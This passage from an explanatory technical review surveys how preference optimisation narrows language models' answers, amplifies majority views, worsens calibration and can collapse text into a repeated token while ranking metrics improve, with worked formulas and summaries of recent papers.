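Researchers had noticed this loss of variety before Olmo 3. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that essays people wrote with InstructGPT's help were less varied in content.

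Other model families also lose variety in post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models from several families for stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned models' stories varied much less than the base models' stories, and larger tuned models generally produced less variety than smaller ones. Asking for several different stories in one request did not close the gap.

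Few users want answers like a base model's, although base models are a convenient standard of comparison. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 leading models with human writers and found the models significantly less varied. Its measure counts the groups of equivalent answers among several samples. If ten answers contain seven versions of one joke and three of another, the count is 2. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), people annotated 1,100 pairs of answers for this purpose, so the measure relies on human judgements of which answers differ.

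Different models can also give similar answers. For its main analysis, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models, which came from several companies. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a single model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". If this is typical, a user who consults several models may get fewer independent ideas than expected.

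Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which differ in topic, vocabulary and format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

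Some evidence of repetition remains despite the criticism, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They dispute the original description of two main clusters, because the other answers included many less common metaphors. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

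Karouzos and colleagues make a better comparison because their base and trained models answered the same prompts, so topic alone can't explain why the distance between answers fell. But their results don't include answers from people, so they don't show how much variety the models should have.

### Too little variety and too much

Skobelev and colleagues address this by measuring models against people. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. Suppose 50% of people choose answer A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. Two people then agree with a probability of

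0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

A model that gives these answers 80%, 10% and 10% of the time has a collision probability of 0.66. Dividing this by the human collision probability gives a ratio of 1.7, and any ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than people. A model that picks each answer a third of the time has a ratio of 0.88, so it is more varied than people, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion.

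Four small instruction-tuned models answered three social surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on more than about 3,000 human answers, the median ratios of all four were within 10% of 1. On programming problems, where the measure was structural similarity to human solutions, two models started out too uniform and two too varied. SFT on human programs moved all four closer to the human level.

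Their mathematical result explains why this should happen with enough data:

|collision probability of people − that of the model| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

SFT reduces this KL divergence when the training examples come from the people the model should imitate. For example, a divergence of 0.04 allows a gap of at most 0.2. If the examples come from two teacher models, SFT moves the model towards the variety of the teachers' answers, which is consistent with the steep loss of variety in the Think models.

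SFT on too few human answers can also do harm. The one model that started close to the human level on the surveys became much too uniform early in training, with a ratio of 2.2 on the American General Social Survey, before it recovered. A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee that a model represents people correctly. In the example above, a model that chose A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50% would match the human collision probability while reversing the majority opinion.

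## How preference training turns a small majority into the default answer

Some of the questions Karouzos and colleagues asked Olmo 3 are about contested values, where no answer is simply correct. When a model's answers to such questions become less varied, it may stop expressing views that many people hold. Preference optimisation can cause this even if the reward model measures people's preferences perfectly and training goes as planned.

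### From 60% of people to 98% of answers

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to a question and 40% prefer answer B. RLHF usually turns such preferences into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

share preferring A = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

The two rewards must then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Let q be the starting model's probability of giving answer A and p the trained model's. Apart from a constant, the KL-penalised objective is

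0.41 × p − β × [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first term favours a high p, and the penalty holds p near q. The objective is highest where its slope is zero, which gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp(0.41/β) = q/(1 − q) × 1.5^(1/β)

This is the two-answer case of Rafailov and colleagues' solution. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training with a KL coefficient of 1 makes it give A 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. A coefficient of 0.1 raises the 1.5 ratio of A to B to the tenth power, so the model gives A about 98% of the time.

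| People who prefer A | Share of A with β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule. The ideal model's probability for an answer is proportional to its starting probability times the share of people who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. They say that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the two right-hand columns are the realistic ones. (The coefficient has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, since halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward.)

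Without a KL penalty, a majority of any size is enough to make its preferred answer the default. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues give the example of an answer preferred by a 51% majority, which an ideal reward maximiser would give every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already pointed out that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

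*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the ideal model gives a probability above zero to every answer the starting model could give. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be tiny. In the bottom row of the table, with β = 0.1, the answer that 20% of people prefer comes up about once in a million tries.

### Why the average score goes up

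This loss raises mean reward. A model that gives A 98% of the time has a mean reward about 0.16 higher than one that gives it 60% of the time, because it gives the higher-scoring answer more often. Judges drawn at random from the population would prefer the first model's answer about 54% of the time if they chose at random between identical answers.

The share of people who get the answer they prefer also rises, from 52% to almost 60%. But this average combines a rise from 60% to 98% among people who prefer A with a fall from 40% to 2% among those who prefer B. A worst-group score would show the fall, but only if someone had recorded which answer each person prefers.

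In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training on such a score, to raise the reward of the worst-off group instead of the average. According to Xiao and colleagues, Chakraborty's team argued that no single reward function can represent diverse preferences. In the example above, the best result for the worst-off group is an even split between A and B. This treats the two groups equally, but it gives the minority more than proportional weight and lowers the share of people who get their preferred answer to 50%.

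### The starting model's own preferences

Xiao and colleagues mainly object that even β = 1 reproduces people's preferences only if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. If it already gives A 90% of the time, the ideal trained model gives A 93% of the time, although only 60% of people prefer it. If it starts at 10%, training with β = 1 raises A only to 14%, so the majority's answer stays rare. Lowering β to 0.1 would make A the default in this case too, at 87%.

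In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the starting model almost never gives one of the answers and training cannot bring it back. To see how often this might matter, they sampled two answers per prompt from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B and compared the starting probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were more even. But these are probabilities of exact wordings, which shrink quickly as texts get longer, even if the model often gives the same opinion in other words. The test therefore probably overstates how one-sided the starting models' opinions are.

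To remove the starting model's influence, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. In theory, the trained model then matches the reward model's preferences exactly. They apply this only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model, so that the trained model doesn't drift into nonsense. For Llama 2 7B with β = 1, the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, so most of it remained. The average answer more than doubled in length, from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6.

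Slocum and colleagues keep some of the starting model's influence. They note that the KL penalty does two jobs at once: it discourages text that the starting model finds improbable, and it encourages variety. Their method gives variety its own coefficient, α, which makes the ideal probability of an answer proportional to

(starting probability)^(β/α) × (share who prefer it)^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a starting model that gives A 90% of the time would end up at 65%, much closer to the 60% of people who prefer it. When asked for stories about a doctor, a model trained with ordinary DPO kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship. The new method produced more variety. Raising the DPO model's sampling temperature to 1.4 also added variety, but it filled the text with non-words. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with an α between the ordinary setting and full proportionality,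 because text quality dropped when α was too high.

### When all the good answers earn the same reward

Xiao, Slocum and their colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty and study cases where the majority's answer earns a higher reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) extends the analysis to RLVR, where all correct answers earn the same reward. It treats training as an attempt to match a target distribution, the ideal solution above. If that target is narrow, a better training algorithm only reaches it more reliably.

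When two answers earn equal rewards, the target keeps them in the starting model's proportions whatever the value of β. Lowering β to let a model explore therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't reliably help either, although many researchers expect it to protect rare answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Suppose a model starts with two correct methods, which it uses 30% and 10% of the time. The target gives them equal probability if the rarer method earns an extra reward of

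β × ln(0.30/0.10)

which is only 0.11 for β = 0.1. Their method adds such a bonus to every answer above a quality threshold, and they report more variety without a loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules.

Equal rewards can still lead to a narrower result than the target if the model cannot match the target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small β makes this worse. For example, the best varied model within reach might be correct 97% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.5 from the starting model, while a narrow model is correct 99% of the time at a divergence of 3. Their scores under the objective are 0.97 − 0.5β and 0.99 − 3β. The varied model scores higher at β = 0.1, but the narrow one scores higher once β falls below 0.008. The paper describes this as a qualitative prediction, and it is unknown how often such trade-offs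 occur in real models.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training instead of its end point. They posted the paper in January 2026 and argue that maximising average reward narrows a model's answers even when the rewards are equal. In a simplified setting where training adjusts each answer's probability directly, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

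(probability of A × advantage of A) − (probability of B × advantage of B)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. Two equally good answers have the same advantage, but the model samples the more common one more often, so that answer gets the larger update and its lead grows.

If training only removed the failures, the two methods with starting shares of 30% and 10% would stay at a ratio of 3 to 1. Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, the ratio grows to about 11 to 1 by the time the failure rate has dropped from 60% to 5%, with the model using the first method 87% of the time and the second 8%.

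Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call the collapse inevitable. The advantages shrink as failures disappear, so the drift slows, and it would stop if every answer earned the same reward. With a KL penalty, the objective has a single best solution. Because the two correct methods earn equal rewards, that solution keeps their original 3-to-1 ratio, and sufficiently long training in the simplified setting would return to it. Without a penalty, every mixture of the two correct methods is equally good, and the one the model reaches depends on the path training takes. The argument therefore applies most to the many RLVR recipes that have dropped the penalty.

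Their remedy divides each answer's reward by the number of sampled answers with the same outcome. If six of eight answers use one method and two use another, each answer using the rarer method gets three times as much reward. On an artificial grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version found all four. This remedy requires a way to tell when two answers count as the same outcome, which is easy on a grid but much harder for essays or opinions.

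### Twelve one-sided models

These derivations describe idealised training. Dierking and colleagues ran an experimental test on opinions, using CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which made twelve runs per model and method. They used SFT on all three of their models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They reserved about half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

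Three measures distinguish the ways a model can narrow. The default is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained side when the prompt names no perspective. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows instructions towards both sides, and as recognised only if it correctly identifies which action fits each side. A model that always picks the trained side therefore scores zero on steerability, even though it follows half the instructions. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 after SFT and then after further training on recognition alone.

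| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default answer moved first. Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps, and it kept falling after the default had settled on the trained side. The results were nearly the same for questions about work and family, topics not covered in training, so the model had learned a general leaning and not just a set of answers.

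A model's default can also collapse while the model remains steerable. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every KL coefficient, but steerability stayed above 80% with a coefficient of 2 and fell below 25% with a coefficient of 0.05. These two models would look equally narrow if tested only with neutral questions, although the one trained with a coefficient of 2 can still serve a user who states a different view.

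### How much of a majority it takes

In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues also varied how much the simulated annotators agreed. With the weakest KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), models trained on unanimous labels defaulted to the trained side 92% of the time. With a 75% majority, the figure was 93%, so the dissenting quarter of the labels did not weaken the default. With a 55% majority, it was 70%, a clear shift but far from a complete collapse.

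The reward models help to explain these numbers. Each training question had only one label, so a 75% majority meant that three quarters of the questions favoured one side. The reward model generalised from these and scored the majority's side higher on nearly all questions, including those it had been trained on with the opposite label. With a 55% majority, the reward models ranked the majority's side first on about two thirds of the test questions, averaged over all dimensions, close to the 70% default of the trained models. Part of the amplification therefore happened during reward model training, before the KL coefficient had any effect. The formula for the ideal model omits this step because it takes the rewards as given.

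The coefficient also mattered. With unanimous annotators, the default was on the trained side 52% of the time with a coefficient of 0.2, 69% with 0.05 and 90% with 0.02. (Dierking and colleagues report the reciprocals of these coefficients.) The exact percentages are uncertain, especially for the stronger penalties. Dierking and colleagues tested the models by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B. With a coefficient of 0.1, for example, the trained models gave the two letters together a probability of only 13%, so their preference between the letters may not match what they would normally write.

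### A view the model no longer recognises

When a model could not be steered to the requested side, it usually also failed to recognise that side. Much less often, it recognised the side but refused to take it. Training the collapsed Llama models on recognition alone restored steerability, although their default answers mostly stayed on the trained side (last column of the table).

The repair doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that training on one kind of prompt may have transferred to the other because their wording is very similar. Recovery was also uneven across the twelve models. One chose its trained side only 35% of the time, and another gave usable free-text answers only 21% of the time.

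The explanation fits a second set of questions less well. Dierking and colleagues used questions from Pew surveys to train Llama towards the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Recognition rose from 13% to 33% during this training, so a loss of recognition cannot explain why steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Training on recognition afterwards still helped here, raising recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%.

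The loss also looks much milder when models answer in their own words. The judge model GPT-5.6-Luna rated free-text answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When the instruction opposed the trained side, Llama's average fell from 6.3 to 5.1. The final models could still argue for the other side to some extent, even though they almost never picked its answer from a list, so the near-total loss in the table applies to choosing between two given options. In free text, the RLHF models with the weakest KL penalty also remained more steerable than some with a stronger one, contrary to the multiple-choice results.

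Commercial training is less one-sided, and its data usually contain instructions to take on different roles, which may preserve steerability. Dierking and colleagues also trained only one model per setting. Some evidence from released models makes the controlled results more plausible, although it cannot separate the effects of preference optimisation from those of the rest of the training. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues' finding that released instruction-tuned models are less steerable than their base models.

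### Setting the mix of views in advance

Recognition training leaves the default where it was. To control the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear, for example 60% and 40%, and adds a second KL penalty that charges the model for departing from this target. For a single prompt, the ideal share of each perspective is then proportional to

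(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − w) × (its target share)^w

where w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the new penalty. If ordinary RLHF would produce 98% and 2%, a w of 0.5 brings the majority's share down to 90%, and a w of 0.9 brings it to 68%. Within each perspective, the model keeps the same preferences among answers as before, so it should still choose the better arguments for each side.

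One judge model identifies the prompts on which several perspectives are reasonable, and a second rates the stance of each answer. The training pools the ratings from all these prompts before comparing them with the target, because a separate estimate for each prompt would require too many samples. A model could avoid the penalty by taking one side on every question about school and the other on every question about work, so a user who repeats the same question might still always get the same view.

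Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run applied a reward to one cultural dimension and a target to another. In the first run, the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of default answers, while the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both dimensions and the two goals conflicted. The same judge model rated the answers during and after training, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement. The method also doesn't specify who should choose the target, and a developer could use it to promote a rare view as easily as to protect one.

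### When a narrow default is better

Preference optimisation is meant to produce much of this narrowing. Suppose that 95% of raters think a model should refuse to explain how to make a poison. A model that matched their split would comply with one request in twenty. If the starting model is equally likely to refuse or comply, and β = 0.1, the optimal model practically always refuses, which is what nearly every developer would want.

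Raters can also disagree because of error rather than different values. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% in the preference data they used and note that researchers attribute much of it to random noise. In that case, favouring the majority helps cancel out individual mistakes. This may be one reason why the quality of their models' answers dropped when they gave variety too much weight.

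When a model knows nothing about the user, it satisfies the most people by giving the majority's answer, even on a question of taste. Dierking and colleagues accept such a default as long as the user can override it. An assistant might suggest a recipe with meat to a stranger, but should switch once the user mentions being vegan. On this view, losing steerability is worse than having a narrow default, because users whom the default doesn't suit can no longer get what they need by asking.

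The argument is weaker when many people rely on the same model and the question has no correct answer. Even if a default suits each anonymous user best on average, millions of people read the same opinion, and few will think to ask for another. Preference optimisation cannot distinguish this case from the request about poison, because its only input is the share of raters who preferred each answer.

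### Too confident about facts

Favouring one answer can worsen a model's calibration even when that answer is correct more often than any other. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early example of an average score hiding this problem, in which RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score but made its calibration worse.

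The formula for the ideal model suggests how both can happen. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% each time, and is right 70% of the time. If the reward for that answer is 0.3 higher than for the other and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 20 and raises the probability to 98%. The model still prefers the same answers, so its score stays at 70% on a test that counts only the most probable answer. But its probabilities now imply that it is almost never wrong, so a program that uses them to decide when to consult a person would let nearly all the errors through.

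Slocum and colleagues expected this effect and report that models trained with their separate variety term were less overconfident on multiple-choice tests. This supports the idea that the KL-penalised objective contributes to the problem. On such tests, a developer can correct much of the overconfidence after training by raising the temperature, since only the probabilities of a few answer letters need to change. In longer answers, a higher temperature affects every token and soon damages the text.

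## When the preference-training metric improves and the text breaks down

Preference optimisation favours the majority's answer even when it works as planned. It can also ruin a model's text while the metric that developers watch during training keeps improving. That metric measures how often the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one, using answer pairs kept out of the training data. The model only has to assign probabilities to existing answers, not write its own, so a model that can no longer write a sentence can still score close to 100%.

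### A loss that depends only on a difference

An answer's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, which equals the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The margin of a pair is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × (margin of the model in training − margin of the reference model))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls whenever the margin grows, whatever happens to the two answers separately.

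In an invented example with β = 0.1, training changes the log-probabilities as follows:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −50 | −55 | 5 | 0.69 |
| After | −70 | −95 | 25 | 0.13 |

The margin has grown fivefold, but the preferred answer has become almost 500 million times less likely. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had risen to −40 and the rejected answer's had fallen to −65. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens long, the typical probability of each token has dropped from 61% to 50%. The lost probability has moved to other tokens, and the loss function doesn't control which ones.

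Each training step pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart, but it does so by changing parameters that both answers share, so making one answer less likely can also make a similar one less likely. The extra weight that DPO gives to wrongly ranked pairs doesn't prevent this. In the example, the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12, which slows the growth of the margin but doesn't stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without any such weighting.

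### Two ways to count a correct ranking

Developers can count correct rankings in two ways, and the results can differ widely. The documentation for Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, defines reward accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer's log-probability has gained more, relative to the reference model, than the rejected answer's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies ranking accuracy, which directly compares the probabilities the model gives the two answers. Suppose training moves the preferred answer's log-probability from −60 to −58 and the rejected answer's from −50 to −52. Reward accuracy counts this pair as correct, although the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

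Most of the preference-tuned models that Chen and colleagues tested had a ranking accuracy below 60%. Zephyr, trained with DPO, scored 42% on one dataset, or 54% after a correction for length, which is relevant because preferred answers tend to be longer and each extra token lowers the total log-probability. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings had been corrected by the time the validation loss was lowest. With β = 0.1, a pair that starts with a margin of −10 changes order only once its loss falls below 0.31, and a pair that starts at −50 changes order only once its loss falls below 0.007.

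Early in training, ranking accuracy and the GPT-4-judged win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still improving at that point, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the problem.

### Which answers gain the lost probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses "likelihood displacement" to mean a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. The paper calls this benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

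Training Llama 3 8B on a single prompt with one-word answers produced both kinds. Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to as low as 3%, but the answers that gained most were variants such as lower-case "yes". Training it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, and the answers that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

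Their explanation starts from how a model chooses a token. The network produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and each token has a list of its own. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction

(numbers of the preferred token) − (numbers of the rejected token)

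If the preferred and rejected tokens are similar, what they have in common cancels out when one vector is subtracted from the other. Suppose "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1), where the first number stands for agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by (1, 1), which changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. Real training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which raises the preferred token's logit, so whether that logit rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

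The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, with similar results on test prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on legal texts can also reduce refusals, but here refusing was the only goal. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another.

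Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers had the least similar hidden states raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised term, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than this filtering did.

### How one token takes over

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found a more extreme failure, in which one meaningless token gains most of the lost probability. They trained Llama 2 7B on 5,383 lists of four answers about driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. Their loss compares the answers' average log-probability per token and, unlike DPO, uses no reference model.

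On 600 unseen lists, the trained model ranked the best answer first 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote answers, 96% were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated the fragment "textt". Li and colleagues repeated the training with other base models, for a total of 17 lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the base training budget of 504 steps. Twelve of these settled on one token, and the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". In a smaller set of runs on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, Llama 2 collapsed onto "Conf".

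To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared the final hidden states before and after training and split each change into two parts:

change at a position = shared offset + remainder specific to that position

The shared offset was nearly the same for every prompt. It also pointed in a similar direction for preferred and rejected answers, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

The ranking loss barely penalises this offset because the offset lowers the scores of the preferred and rejected answers by almost the same amount. Li and colleagues added the offset from the Llama 2 driving run to the hidden states of the untrained base model. The average log-probability per token fell by 65.1 for the preferred answers and by 65.2 for the rejected ones. A drop of that size destroys the model's ability to write but leaves the margin between the two scores almost unchanged.

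The offset also raises each token's logit by an amount that stays the same at every position, and "Conf" gets the largest boost. Suppose the base model's most likely next token has a logit 17 points above that of "Conf". If the offset raises "Conf" by 10 points relative to that token, the text hardly changes. If it raises "Conf" by 20, "Conf" leads by 3 points and becomes about 20 times as likely as the other token. Because the same boost applies at the next position, the model keeps writing "Conf".

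Across 510 training snapshots, the token was never the most likely choice at a majority of positions when its typical boost was smaller than the gap it had to close. A boost larger than the gap did not guarantee collapse. In Llama 3.2 3B, the boost reached 2.75 times the gap, and the model still wrote fairly normal text.

Li and colleagues have strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse, because they could both create the collapse and remove it. Adding the offset to an untrained model made one token dominate its output on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed Llama 2 model's logits reduced the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%. The repaired model still did not use the required answer format, which it had never learned.

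### Better ranking, worse judgements

Li and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate in 17 training runs of Llama 2 on UltraFeedback, separate from the 17 lineages. To measure win rate, they used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare each trained model's answers to 300 unseen prompts with the base model's. Runs with higher ranking accuracy tended to have lower win rates, with a rank correlation of −0.78. A second reward model gave −0.79.

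The runs fall into two groups. Six runs, using DPO or a supervised term, had ranking accuracies of 63% to 66% and win rates of 52% to 68%. The other eleven had accuracies of 67% to 76% and win rates of 6% to 26%. Within those eleven, the correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate, calculated from the published figures, is only about −0.3. Much of the overall correlation therefore reflects differences between training methods, and it does not mean that each improvement in ranking makes text worse. Still, a developer who used ranking accuracy to choose among these methods would have picked one that produced some of the worst text.

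### Penalising the shared offset

To prevent collapse, Li and colleagues subtract the shared offset from the hidden states before scoring the rejected answers, so the model cannot lower those scores by enlarging the offset. They also penalise the offset's length, its largest boost to any token, or both. On the driving data, they add a supervised term.

The method prevented collapse at three times the base budget in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and at the base budget in Mistral 7B. No token received more than about 20% of the lost probability, and the models still ranked 94% to 96% of held-out pairs correctly. With the supervised term alone, a rare token received 71% of the lost probability in Llama 2.

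The benefit for readers is less clear. In the same comparison, 2% of the answers were degenerate with the supervised term alone, against 6% to 12% with the offset penalty. With a supervised term, the rare token tends to take over only after the answer has ended, where a reader may never see it. On UltraFeedback, the judge preferred the model's answers to the base model's 65% of the time with the full method and 64% with the supervised term alone. A version with an offset penalty but no supervised term won only 17% of the time, so the supervised term seems to matter more for text quality than the penalty does.

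Li and colleagues ran their two main Llama 2 settings with three random seeds and nearly everything else with one. They used only two datasets and tuned the penalties on the driving data. At six times the base budget, they tested the penalties only on OLMo models, and OLMo 2 still degraded.

### How common the failure is in ordinary training

Likelihood displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on the same 100 preference pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred answers and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones.

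But displacement does not always occur. When Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of UltraFeedback, the subsets with the least similar hidden states made the preferred answers more likely. Some reports also use the term loosely. *ACPO* (2026) describes displacement in a model that handles images, but the preferred answers' reward, measured relative to the reference model, rose and then fell only to about +2. A reward above zero means those answers were still more likely than before training.

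Displacement isn't always harmful, either. Razin and colleagues suggest that it may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO has improved many models. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a slightly lower likelihood of preferred answers could improve the output of two Cohere models, possibly by making it more varied. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), one method designed to prevent displacement scored less than half as well as ordinary DPO on both reported measures.

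The risk is probably greater on tasks where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four papers in which DPO tended to weaken models' mathematics and reasoning. Meta added a supervised term to DPO for Llama 3, partly to keep preferred answers from becoming less likely, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a similar term for the 300-billion-parameter Ling model.

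Collapse onto one token seems much rarer in ordinary training, because the usual losses stop widening the margin sooner. Li and colleagues estimate that a loss has nearly stopped doing so once β times the margin reaches 5. Their main loss averages over tokens and has a β of 0.12, so it keeps widening the margin until it reaches 5/0.12, or about 42 per token. DPO sums over tokens instead, so with β = 0.1 and answers of 182 tokens, it stops at 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 per token. SimPO also averages over tokens, but it stops at 2.4 to 3.0 because its β is larger.

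| Loss and starting model | Budget | Degenerate answers | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama 2 base | 1× | 99% | 25% |
| DPO, Llama 2 base | 1× | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama 2 base | 3× | 1% | 66% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 base (all weights trained) | 1× | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, Llama 2 base (all weights trained) | 3× | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama 3 8B after SFT | 1× | 1.3% | 63% |
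| SimPO, Llama 3 8B after SFT | 3× | 0% | 34% |

DPO at its usual setting did not break down, even with three times the budget. Its reference model does not explain this, because adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. The row for SimPO after SFT at the base budget is closest to normal practice, since it uses the official settings and about three quarters of the usual number of examples. That model improved, and a longer run made it worse without causing repetition. Overtraining therefore looks like a more realistic danger than collapse into one repeated word. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports this, as it reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO and two related methods in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

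### What would have caught each failure

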